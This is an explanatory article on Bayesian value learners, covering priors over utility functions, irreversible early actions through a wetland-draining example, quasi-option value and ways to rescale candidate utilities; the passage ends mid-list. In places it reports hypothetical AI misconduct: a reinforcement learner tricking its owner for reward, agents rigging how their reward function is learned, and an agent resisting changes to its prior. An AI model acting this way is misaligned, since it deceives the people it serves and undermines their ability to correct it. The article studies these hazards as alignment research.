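# Priors over utility functions and the irreversible early actions of Bayesian value learners

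## What a Bayesian value learner is and where its prior enters

A Bayesian value learner is an agent, so far mostly theoretical, that learns which utility function it should maximize. Its designers give it a set of candidate utility functions and a starting probability for each. These starting probabilities are its prior. The agent updates the probabilities as it receives evidence, such as people's choices. At every step, it takes the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates according to their current probabilities. Until the evidence outweighs the prior, the agent's actions depend largely on its designers' guesses, and some of those actions may be irreversible.

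Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed such agents as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes a reward signal. Dewey argued that maximizing reward is not a human goal, and that very capable reinforcement learners would therefore often work against human goals. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with an owner who occasionally calls an action "friendly". A reinforcement learner trained on that word does best by getting the owner to say it as often as possible, by trickery if necessary. A value learner treats the word as evidence about which utility function is right, and tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

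### The decision rule

The agent performs an action and the environment returns an observation, and this repeats for a fixed number of turns. The full record of actions and observations is the interaction history, written $h$. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each complete history, with higher numbers for better histories. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, credits Laurent Orseau with the general notion of a "utility agent", a reinforcement learner with a bounded utility function on histories in place of reward.

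If the agent knew its utility function, it would choose the action $a$ that maximizes $\sum_h P_1(h \mid \text{past}, a)\,U(h)$. Here $P_1$ is the agent's forecast: how probable each complete history is, given what has happened so far and the action under consideration. Dewey's rule keeps the forecast and replaces the single $U$ with an average over the pool:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid \text{past}, a)\, \sum_U U(h)\, P_2(U \mid h)$$

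A Bayesian value learner evaluates each possible action by considering every complete history that could follow it. For each history, it calculates the utility under each candidate utility function, weights that utility by the candidate's probability given the whole history, and adds up the results. It then multiplies this sum by the probability of the history, totals these products over all histories, and chooses the action with the largest total.

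The term $P_2(U \mid h)$ depends on the whole history, including future observations, and this can determine whether the agent has a reason to ask about its goal. Suppose an office agent has to keep or discard an old letter. One candidate utility function, "clear", gives 1 to a discarded letter and 0 to a kept one. The other, "archive", does the reverse. With even odds between them, either action has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking the owner first and then obeying is worth nearly 1, but only if the agent scores the result with the probabilities it will have after the answer. If it uses its present probabilities, obeying is still worth 0.5, so asking appears to have no benefit.

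The inner sum, $\sum_U U(h)P_2(U \mid h)$, is a function of histories, so a value learner is formally an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with one complicated utility function. The prior is a component of that function, so under Dewey's rule it is closer to a part of the agent's goal than to a temporary opinion about that goal.

### From prior to posterior

Dewey's rule does not fix where $P_2$ comes from. The Bayesian answer is to start from a prior $P(U)$ and a likelihood $P(h \mid U)$, the assumed probability of the evidence in $h$ if $U$ were the true utility function, meaning the one that the designers or users want maximized. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

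$$P_2(U \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{U'} P(h \mid U')\,P(U')}$$

The likelihood can be very strict. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter gave their agent a prior over a class of utility functions on states of the world. In the simplest version, each observed reward exactly equals the true utility of the current state. Any utility function that assigns that state a different value therefore gets probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

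Human choices are messier evidence, because people make mistakes. The usual likelihood makes better options more probable without making them certain. If $V_U(c)$ is the value of option $c$ according to candidate $U$, then

$$P(\text{person chooses } c \mid U) = \frac{e^{\beta V_U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta V_U(c')}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, so the agent learns nothing from their choices, and when $\beta$ is large they almost never err. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, is based on this formula.

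Return to the letters, with a prior that leans towards clearing and with $\beta = 2$. The agent sees the owner keep one letter:

- Prior: 0.8 for "clear", 0.2 for "archive".
- Likelihood of keeping: $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$ under "clear", $e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 0.88$ under "archive".
- Posterior for "archive": $0.2 \times 0.88 \,/\, (0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.12) \approx 0.65$.

One choice has reversed the agent's preference, and three such choices in a row would bring "archive" to 99 percent. The number of choices needed depends on both the prior and the assumed $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, reaching the same confidence takes twelve choices. With $\beta = 2$ and a prior of one in a thousand for "archive", it takes six. If the prior is zero, no number of choices is enough, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the result is always zero.

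Evidence also changes the relative probability of two candidates only if they assign it different likelihoods. If every observed choice is equally likely under both, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors, however much data the learner has. This matters because behaviour reveals only a small part of what people value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that value learning mostly works by inferring values from behaviour, so a system has to predict the values that people's actions can't show from a limited sample. He proposes that human values have a rational structure, which lets a learner infer some values from others. In Bayesian terms, this is a proposal about which prior to use.

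### What the agent expects to find out

At the first step the agent has no history, so every probability in Dewey's rule is a prior probability, including those in its forecast of its own learning. The office agent, which starts with 0.2 on "archive", can calculate how watching the owner make one choice would change that probability. It assigns a 27 percent chance to seeing the owner keep a letter, which would raise "archive" to 0.65, and a 73 percent chance to seeing the owner discard one, which would lower it to 0.03. Watching has value because the first result would change what the agent does.

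Suppose instead that the prior on "archive" is one in a thousand. Seeing the owner keep one letter would raise it to less than one percent. The agent would still discard the next letter, so watching a single choice has no value to it. The owner would have to keep four letters out of four to change the agent's decision, and the agent puts the chance of that at about 0.08 percent. If "archive" is the true utility function, the chance is 60 percent, assuming that the owner chooses as the formula with $\beta = 2$ predicts. An agent that gives the true utility function too low a prior therefore also underestimates how much it would learn from watching, and it will give up too little to get the evidence that would correct it.

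Nothing else in the rule makes up for this, because an exact expected-utility maximizer values information only instrumentally, through planning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts it with agents that place a direct value on learning. In the decision model in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an action is worth its immediate utility plus its information value, and the agent computes both from its current beliefs. A prior can therefore stop learning altogether, and *AIXIjs* includes a demonstration of a "dogmatic" prior that keeps a Bayesian agent from exploring.

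In the first letters example, the two possible posteriors average to the prior: $0.27 \times 0.65 + 0.73 \times 0.03 \approx 0.2$. Coherent Bayesian beliefs always have this property. The agent can expect to become more certain, but it cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Dewey used this to argue that a value learner with well-behaved probabilities cannot push its beliefs towards a convenient utility function. However, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are separate terms, and the designers have to make them consistent with each other.

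*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of whichever parent is asked first. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. If the mother would certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a reward function by picking a parent, and maximises expected reward by asking the mother. The two cases use the same learning rule and differ only in the prior over environments.

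Keeping the average probability of each reward function fixed is not enough either. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its colour, and it will be rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns its point when the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half either way, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easy. Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger condition, uninfluenceability, that rules this out. Under this condition, the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's observations only tell it which environment it is likely to be in. Bostrom's version of value learning, as summarised in *Superintelligence 21*, has this structure, with a prior over possible worlds and a second prior over the correct values in each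 world.

### Irreversible actions and concentration

An action is irreversible for a utility function $U$ if it lowers $V_U(h)$, the highest expected utility under $U$ that any policy can still reach from history $h$. This definition includes every wasted minute, so the size of the drop is what matters. Irreversibility depends on the utility function, not on whether the physical change is permanent. A burned match can't be restored, but that seldom matters. Shredding a letter loses nothing if "clear" is true, but if "archive" is true, no later action can make up the loss. The same holds on a larger scale for draining a wetland, the example worked out below.

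The posterior has concentrated when nearly all of its weight lies on one candidate, or on candidates under which the same actions are best. The second case counts because an agent can act well without settling every question about value. For example, it can correctly keep the owner's letters without ever learning whether the owner wants them for sentimental reasons or for the tax office. A concentrated posterior can still be wrong. If the true utility function is missing from the pool, the posterior may well settle on another candidate that predicts the evidence better than its rivals, and the agent's own calculations will not reveal the error.

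Until its posterior concentrates, the agent acts on something close to its prior. Much theoretical work sets this period aside. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* considers whether a system with unlimited computing power and data could learn a utility function that captures what humans care about. It lists using the utility function to choose actions "before it has converged" among the practical problems that this assumption lets one ignore.

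### The part that Dewey left open

Dewey's result is that a value learner can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, provided that its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. Dewey conceded that designing the pool of candidate functions and their probabilities is "crucial and nontrivial", and did not offer a design. *Superintelligence 21* suggests research into what kind of prior such an agent should have, and over what kind of value functions. One participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could produce a pool containing an adequate function.

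*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) approaches the same difficulty through training data, without using Dewey's formula. Soares wants to know how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. He considers it hopeless to write the values down by hand, because a strong optimizer may push any dimension of value the goal omits to an extreme. Learning from labelled examples has a related problem, which he calls unforeseen inductions. Suppose the training data rate scenes of happy people highly and scenes of pointless suffering poorly. "Happy people are good" fits the data, but so does "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are good", which a machine could satisfy with animatronics. No label distinguishes these hypotheses, so for a Bayesian learner their likelihoods cancel and the prior alone determines which it favors.

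Soares's suggested remedy is for the system to identify dimensions on which its data give no information, and ask the operators about them. But it has to know which gaps are worth asking about. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and only asks whether brains are necessary long after the operators have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind. A learner needs that sense of relevance before it has much evidence, so some of it has to come from the prior or from a good model of the operators.

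Designers may be unable to replace a bad prior once the agent is operating. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, argues that an agent under "moral uncertainty" can learn values through observation and interaction, but would still have an incentive to resist changes to the uncertainty framework itself if that framework were flawed. This also follows from Dewey's rule, because the agent uses its current prior to score every future, including the one in which its designers have rewritten that prior.

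## When acting on the prior causes a loss that cannot be undone

A value learner with two candidate utility functions has to decide whether to drain a wetland. Under $U_1$, which values farmland and little else, draining is worth +10. Under $U_2$, which also values the wetland's wildlife, draining is worth −100. Leaving the wetland alone is worth 0 under both. The learner can drain now, or wait one period and find out for certain which candidate is true. A gain made one period later is worth 0.9 times as much. Draining is permanent, so if $U_2$ is true, no later policy can bring the learner back from −100 to 0.

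### Two thresholds

Let $p$ be the prior probability of $U_2$. Draining now has an expected utility of $10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$.

A learner that ignores future evidence compares the expected utility of draining the wetland, $10 - 110p$, with 0, the value of leaving it alone. It drains whenever $p$ is below 1/11 (about 0.091). A learner that follows Dewey's rule also considers waiting. After the wait it would drain under $U_1$ and leave the wetland alone under $U_2$, so waiting is worth $0.9 \times 10(1-p) = 9 - 9p$. It drains at once only if $10 - 110p$ is greater than $9 - 9p$, which means $p$ must be below 1/101 (about 0.0099).

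At $p = 0.05$, draining is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 8.55. The learner that ignores future evidence drains, while the one that foresees it waits, which saves the wetland if $U_2$ is true. At $p = 0.005$, draining is worth 9.45 and waiting 8.955, so both learners drain. The learner that foresees the evidence makes no reasoning error, but it acts one period before it would have learned the truth. Its expected gain over waiting is 0.495, and it loses 100 if $U_2$ is true.

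With a benefit $b$ under $U_1$, a harm $H$ under $U_2$ and a discount factor $\delta$, the learner drains at once if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{(1-\delta)\,b}{H}$$

The numerator on the right is the loss from a needless wait, here 1, and the denominator is the loss from a wrong drain, here 100. The learner therefore drains at once when it considers $U_1$ more than a hundred times as likely as $U_2$. If it ignored the evidence to come, the factor $(1-\delta)$ would drop out and odds of ten to one would be enough. This assumes that the 10 and the 100 are in the same units, which is a separate problem covered in the next section.

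### The value of not having drained yet

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, when they considered whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors development too much when development is irreversible and more information will arrive later. Arrow and Fisher called the term that this analysis omits "quasi-option value". In the wetland example, omitting it changes the decision whenever $p$ lies between 0.0099 and 0.091.

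Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives quasi-option value using two periods. An analyst who ignores new information chooses the second-period action with the highest expected benefit and gets the maximum of the expected values, while one who plans to choose after the information arrives gets the expected value of the maximum. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the difference is the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development. Subtracting it from the value of developing now leads even the analyst who ignores new information to the right first-period choice.

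In the wetland example, suppose $p$ is below 1/11. If no evidence arrives, a learner that has put off draining will drain in the next period anyway, so waiting is worth $0.9(10 - 110p)$. If evidence does arrive, waiting is worth $9 - 9p$. The difference is $90p$, because with probability $p$ the evidence prevents a loss of 100 one period from now.

A second kind of option value comes from finance, through the work of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on irreversible investment. Fisher argued that the two were equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains why they are not:

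- The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker has postponed the project.
- The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the net value of postponing, given that the decision-maker will learn. It equals the best result available from acting now or later, minus the best result available from acting now or never.

Traeger also separates out a "simple option value", which is the value of being able to carry out the project later without having learned anything. By Traeger's rule, the project should go ahead now only if doing it now, compared with never doing it, is worth more than both of these option values combined. For the wetland, the figures are:

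| Prior on $U_2$ | Drain now | Wait for evidence | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −12 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 8.55 | 4.05 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 0.005 | 9.45 | 8.955 | 8.505 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the quasi-option value is still positive, but the learner drains. It would gain 0.45 from learning but lose 0.945 by delaying the draining. The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero because waiting is no better than draining now. A designer therefore can't conclude from a positive quasi-option value that the learner will wait. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about land, and add that Arrow and Fisher never denied that immediate development could be the right choice.

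Adding the quasi-option value to the learner's utility as a bonus for caution would also be a mistake, because it would count that value twice. Dewey's rule already includes it by scoring each future with the probabilities the learner will have by then. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, quotes the economist A. Myrick Freeman and his co-authors as saying that a decision-maker who already plans optimally around future information has no reason to calculate the quasi-option value, which only measures the improvement over a worse way of deciding.

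Estimates of option value from real cases are rare. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, work through a partly hypothetical case of a mountain tract in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. They assume a 25 percent chance that preserving the tract brings any benefit. The expected future benefit of development is \$3.111 billion, against \$0.763 billion for preservation. The option value is still \$0.328 billion, and development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than this amount.

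The OECD chapter also reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. Similarly, the value learner does better by foreseeing evidence, which lowers the threshold from 0.091 to 0.0099, but whether $p$ is above the new threshold still depends on the prior.

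### What removes the protection

**Too little weight on the true candidate.** In the wetland example, the learner waits if the true candidate has probability 0.05 but drains at once if it has probability 0.005, a difference that a designer writing down a prior can easily overlook because both mean "unlikely". Understating the harm has the same effect as understating the probability, because the threshold depends on the candidate's value of $H$. If the true loss is 100 but the loss is only 10 under the version of $U_2$ in the pool, the learner drains at once for any $p$ below 1/11, even though it foresees the evidence.

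With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner drains at once only if $p$ is below about 0.001. With a factor of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.048. Delaying the answer has the same effect as making the learner less patient. At $p = 0.05$ and the original factor of 0.9, the learner will wait seven periods for an answer but not eight. A 10 percent chance per period of losing the opportunity to drain would also act like a discount factor of 0.9, so a learner that expects to lose the opportunity has a reason to drain sooner.

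**Evidence that the learner doesn't expect**

The OECD chapter notes that without an opportunity to learn, there is no quasi-option value. Suppose waiting a period reveals the truth with some probability and otherwise reveals nothing. At $p = 0.05$, the learner waits if it estimates that probability at above 10 percent and drains if its estimate is lower.

Weak evidence also narrows the band. Suppose the learner can make only one observation, which points to the right candidate three times out of four. It now drains at once for any $p$ below about 0.040, whereas before it did so only below 0.0099. At $p = 0.02$, for example, it would drain even after an observation in favor of $U_2$, so it gains nothing by waiting.

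The learner may be wrong about how much it will learn by waiting. If its likelihood treats people's choices as mostly noise, it will expect to learn little from them and will drain the wetland, even if the choices it was about to see would have been clear. Designers can therefore give $U_2$ a reasonable prior and still lose the wetland because the learner models the evidence poorly.

Sometimes only the irreversible action can supply the evidence. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Freeman, and separately J. R. Miller and F. Lad, pointed out in 1984 that this assumption can fail. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning" and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the California coast, where someone has to drill to find out whether a geological structure holds any.

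In the wetland example, suppose that waiting teaches the learner nothing, but draining a tenth of the wetland shows which candidate is true. This trial gains 1 under $U_1$ and loses 10 under $U_2$. If $U_1$ is true, the learner drains the rest in the next period for a discounted gain of 8.1, so the expected value of the trial is $9.1 - 19.1p$. At $p = 0.2$, draining everything at once is worth −12, so a learner without the trial option would leave the wetland alone. A learner with the option destroys a tenth of the wetland to learn which candidate is true, for an expected gain of 5.28. It will do this for any $p$ between about 0.01 and 0.48.

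How much harm this does depends on how large the trial has to be. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about land, where they doubt that dependent learning is the usual case. Uncertainty about the benefits of preservation is mostly a matter for research that doesn't require clearing the site, such as testing native plants for medicinal uses. The learner can likewise research many questions about human values by asking people before it acts. It is less clear that asking works for outcomes nobody has experienced, since people may discover what they think only after the change has happened.

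The trial also departs from the assumption that the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some standard conclusions need changing when development can stop at any level between none and full. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect, the greater caution called for by irreversibility and learning, holds more widely than economists had generally recognized. It fails, however, when the decision-maker has a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning a strong preference for benefits spread evenly over time.

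**Waiting can also do irreversible harm.** So far, leaving the wetland alone has kept every option open, with no loss except from discounting. Now suppose a period of waiting lets a disease spread from the standing water to a nearby village, a lasting harm of 5 under both candidate utility functions. At $p = 0.05$, the value of waiting falls from 8.55 to 3.55, and draining, at 4.5, becomes the better choice. The learner may well be right to drain, since both options do permanent damage.

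Accumulating pollution is an example. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr model a planner who watches a stock of pollutant that decays slowly and fluctuates at random. The planner can make a single nonrefundable payment to lower emissions permanently. Paying early risks wasting the money, while paying late allows damage that lasts as long as the pollutant does. Saphores and Carr calculate the stock level at which the planner should pay. When the fluctuations are small, a little more uncertainty can raise or lower that level, depending on how the cost of the cut compares with the damage it prevents. When the fluctuations are large enough, the planner should pay immediately, because expected damage grows with their size and the cost of the cut does not.

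The effect of uncertainty also depends on what the planner is uncertain about. Saphores and Carr contrast their result with earlier work by Pindyck, who assumed that the planner was unsure how to value the damage, not how much pollutant there would be. In his model, greater uncertainty delays investment in cutting emissions. A value learner is closer to Pindyck's planner, because it is unsure about values. If his result carries over, the learner would put off cutting emissions while it worked out how bad pollution is, and the pollutant would keep accumulating. A general instruction to wait when uncertain would make this worse.

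### How long the early period lasts

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, because each observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Suppose that every observation favors the true candidate 3 to 1. A probability of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of observations needed is the smallest $n$ for which

$$3^n \times \frac{\text{prior}}{1-\text{prior}} \ge 19$$

| Prior on the true candidate | Observations needed to reach 95% |
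|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 8 |
| 0.000001 | 16 |
| 0 | never |

The last row covers a true utility function that is missing from the pool, so its prior is zero. If the prior is above zero, making it ten times smaller means that correcting it takes only about two more observations. This is the usual reason for thinking that the choice of prior matters little in the long run, and it is right about the learner's beliefs.

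Evidence that would change the learner's decision can arrive too late, as the wetland example shows. The learner assigns $U_2$ a probability of $p = 0.005$ and drains the wetland before it receives any further evidence. A single observation favoring $U_2$ by 3 to 1 would raise $p$ to about 0.015, which is enough for the learner to wait for the full answer. Three such observations would raise $p$ to about 0.12, and the learner would then leave the wetland alone even if it expected to learn nothing more.

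These counts are also optimistic, since they assume that every observation favors the true candidate. If people choose in line with the true candidate only three times out of four, each mistaken choice cancels a correct one, and the average number of observations needed doubles, from 8 to 16 for a prior of 0.005. How many actions the learner takes before it reaches 95 percent also depends on how often evidence arrives. If it takes a thousand actions between human answers, it will take 8,000 even when it needs only eight answers.

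### Whether it pays to work out one's values first

The wetland learner knows what its candidates are and only has to find out which is true. An agent can also be unsure about its values because it hasn't yet noticed differences that would matter to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies that case and proves that, under certain conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. The result parallels I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under broad conditions, free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility.

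The proof starts with the agent's best current act, $A$, such as "drain the wetland". The agent then distinguishes two ways of doing it, perhaps draining the whole site or sparing the spring at its center. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the utilities it will assign to them after reflection, and let $q$ be the probability it will then give to the first way, supposing that it does $A$. London and Mohseni need two conditions:

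- *Refinement reflection.* The agent's present valuation of $A$ equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection: $U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}[q u_1 + (1-q) u_2]$.
- *Refinement uncertainty.* The agent gives some positive probability to $u_1$ and $u_2$ being different.

An agent that can choose between the two finer acts expects to do better than one that commits to the bundle, because the larger of two different numbers exceeds any weighted average that gives both some weight. Suppose the learner thinks one way of draining is worth 7 and the other 2, but has no idea which is which. It gives each way a weight of one half, so it values draining at 4.5. Reflection won't change that average, but it will let the learner pick the way that is worth 7, so it expects to gain 2.5.

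The reflection condition is the equivalent, for values, of the earlier point that a coherent agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. It also limits what the theorem can do for a value learner, because the agent calculates the expected gain from its own current distribution over what reflection might reveal. The theorem implies that the agent should expect to do better by its own standards, not that reflection will bring it closer to what its designers want. If its distribution gives almost no weight to the distinction that matters, the expected gain is still positive but may be tiny.

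When reflection itself causes a loss, a tiny gain is not enough to justify it. London and Mohseni consider a sequence of refinements, each causing the same fixed loss, with expected gains that shrink towards zero. The best policy is to continue as long as the next refinement's expected gain is at least as large as that loss. If the first refinement's expected gain is smaller, the agent should never refine. Likewise, the wetland learner at $p = 0.005$ should not delay to learn, because it expects to gain 0.45 from learning and to lose 0.945 from the delay.

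Another of their results suggests how a learner might act without relying on the prior. When one of an agent's two values favors an act and the other opposes it, a finer description of the act may reveal a version that is better than every alternative on both values. For the wetland, this might be a way of draining the old farm ditches that leaves the marsh intact and is worth 11 under $U_1$ and 1 under $U_2$. The learner could choose it without knowing $p$ or how the units of the two candidates compare. London and Mohseni show that refinement finds such an act with positive probability, as long as the agent's expectations allow for one, but they don't guarantee that one exists.

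## Putting candidate utility functions on one scale

The wetland learner waits at $p = 0.05$ because a loss of 100 under $U_2$ counts ten times as much as a gain of 10 under $U_1$. Nothing in the two utility functions supports that comparison. A utility function represents a ranking of gambles, and multiplying it by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. If the designers divide $U_2$ by 100, draining is worth −1 under it. Draining at once then has an expected utility of 9.45 and waiting 8.55, so the learner drains.

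The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains in *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* that adding a constant to a candidate utility function doesn't affect which option has the highest weighted sum, because it raises every option equally, but rescaling the candidate can. A prior therefore doesn't determine what a value learner will do until the designers have also fixed the candidates' units.

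### Scale works like prior weight

If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the designers multiply it by a scale $s_i$, the learner chooses the option $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i\, s_i\, U_i(a)$$

Only the products $p_i s_i$ affect the choice. Dividing $U_2$ by 100 has the same effect as dividing the odds on it by 100, from 1 to 19 to 1 to 1,900. Evidence doesn't remove the error, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds but doesn't change the scale. If each observation favors $U_2$ by 3 to 1, the learner needs four or five extra observations to offset the factor of 100.

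This assumes that rescaling leaves the likelihoods unchanged, but in the formula for human choice it changes them. Dividing $U_2$ by 100 at a fixed $\beta$ makes the predicted choices of people who hold $U_2$ almost random, so the designers would have to multiply $\beta$ by 100 for that candidate.

The letters example avoids this problem because "clear" and "archive" are mirror images. Armstrong calls exact symmetry the one clear and easy case. For other cases, a commenter on his post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving one dollar the same value under every candidate. The commenter later found an error that ruled this out for moral uncertainty, but still thought it sane for value learning. The method fails for a candidate that gives money almost no value, because matching the dollar's value would enormously inflate that candidate's other utilities.

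### Equal range

Range normalization rescales each candidate so that its best and worst options differ by 1. If the options for the wetland are to drain it now, wait for evidence, or leave it alone for good, $U_1$ ranges from 0 to 10 and $U_2$ from −100 to 0. After rescaling, draining gains 1 under $U_1$ and loses 1 under $U_2$. The learner then drains immediately for any $p$ below 0.091, compared with 0.0099 in the original units.

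The threshold also depends on which options the designers include:

| Options | Range of $U_1$ | Range of $U_2$ | Drains at once if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now, wait, leave alone | 10 | 100 | 0.091 |
| Drain now, wait | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| First three, plus poisoning a lake (0 under $U_1$, −10,000 under $U_2$) | 10 | 10,000 | 0.91 |
| First three, plus salting the farms (−990 under $U_1$, 0 under $U_2$) | 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 |

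The learner would never poison the lake, since leaving everything alone is at least as good under both candidates. But including the option of poisoning it reduces the wetland to a hundredth of what is at stake under $U_2$, so the learner drains the wetland at once even at $p = 0.9$.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest measuring the spread only over the Pareto frontier, which excludes an option if another is better under one candidate and at least as good under the rest. This removes the lake and the salted farms. Unfortunately, it also removes the option of leaving the wetland alone, because waiting is worth 9 under $U_1$ and 0 under $U_2$. The result is the second row of the table, where losing 1 through delay under $U_1$ counts as much as losing 100 under $U_2$.

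This is a general problem with "narrow" methods, which rescale the candidates separately for each decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that with two options, all such methods choose the option preferred by candidates with more total probability. They prefer "broad" methods, which measure the spread of each candidate's utilities across all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how probable each decision was before any evidence. A broad method can treat one decision as important and another as trivial under the same candidate. It also keeps the scale fixed as the agent learns, so the agent doesn't make choices it knows it will regret when the scale changes.

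Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that broad methods are hard to apply, since an agent often won't know where an option falls among all possible options. They accept this because they are looking for a criterion of right action, which doesn't have to be usable as a procedure. A value learner does need a procedure, so the difficulty is more serious for its designers.

Equal range also gives too much weight to strict rules, as their example of Sophie shows. She gives 1 percent credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Equalizing the ranges makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people into agony, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001 percent. A value learner that scaled its candidate utility functions this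 way would follow almost any strict rule among them from the first step, even one that is very probably wrong.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend equalizing the variance instead, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. Their aim is for equally probable theories to have an "equal say", and they give two arguments:

- A function that assigns every option the same value has no influence on a decision. They therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest function of this kind. With ordinary Euclidean distance, equal influence means equal variance, although another natural measure of distance leads back to equal range.
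- The second argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose a theory gains a tiny amount of probability. How much better does the agent's decision then become, on average, by that theory's own standard? Under their assumptions, only equal variance makes this improvement the same for every theory.

With the three wetland options counted equally, the learner now drains at once for any $p$ below 0.095, so it is hardly more careful than under equal range. Equal variance has the advantage that one extreme option counts for less in a large set. Sophie's ban on lying, which sorts nearly all options into two widely separated groups, also loses much of its excess influence.

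Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, is less convinced by equal variance. Listing an option more than once can change the scale under equal variance but not under equal range. In the wetland example, listing ten equivalent ways of leaving the site alone lowers the threshold to 0.072, and listing ten equivalent ways of draining it raises the threshold to 0.119. At $p = 0.1$, whether the wetland survives depends on how designers list the options. Armstrong also worries that irrelevant facts, such as the color of the ink in a proposal, can change the variance even if no candidate assigns them any value. Although he calls equal range the "dumbest" method, he finds that it has the best formal properties of those he compares.

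### Scaling by what the learner could gain

The method Armstrong found most appealing scales each candidate by the difference in expected utility between its best policy and a random one. This difference measures how much an agent devoted to that candidate could achieve. If the random policy chooses at random among the three wetland options, the learner drains the wetland at once for any $p$ below 0.083.

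In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong points out that "random" is poorly defined. If an agent acts by typing a letter, with A for one action, B for another and every other key for doing nothing, a random policy will mostly do nothing. He instead proposes the "random dictator" baseline, which picks a candidate according to its probability and then follows that candidate's best policy. Duplicate options and options that are bad under every candidate don't affect this baseline.

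The drawback, as Armstrong noticed, is that this counts each probability twice. In the wetland example, suppose waiting is the best policy under $U_2$. The random dictator drains with probability $1-p$, so it falls short of the best result by $p$ under $U_1$ and by $100(1-p)$ under $U_2$. Dividing by these amounts gives extra weight to the candidate that was already more probable. At $p = 0.05$, the case for draining at once outweighs the case for waiting by $19^2$, or 361 to 1, and the learner drains for any $p$ below one half.

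### Bargaining and voting

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid common units altogether by treating moral theories as parties to a negotiation. They adapt the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics for dividing the gains from an agreement. Applied to a value learner, it selects the option that maximizes

$$\prod_i \big(U_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the value under candidate $i$ if the parties fail to agree. Rescaling a candidate multiplies this product by the same factor for every option, so the choice stays the same.

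The result depends on the disagreement point, the list of values $d_i$, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling way to set it. For the wetland at $p = 0.05$, with lotteries between options allowed, three of their suggestions lead to very different behavior:

- If $d$ is the worst value under each candidate among the three options, the learner drains at once with probability $1 - 10p$, which is 50 percent.
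- If $d$ is the worst value on the Pareto frontier, that probability is $1-p$, or 95 percent.
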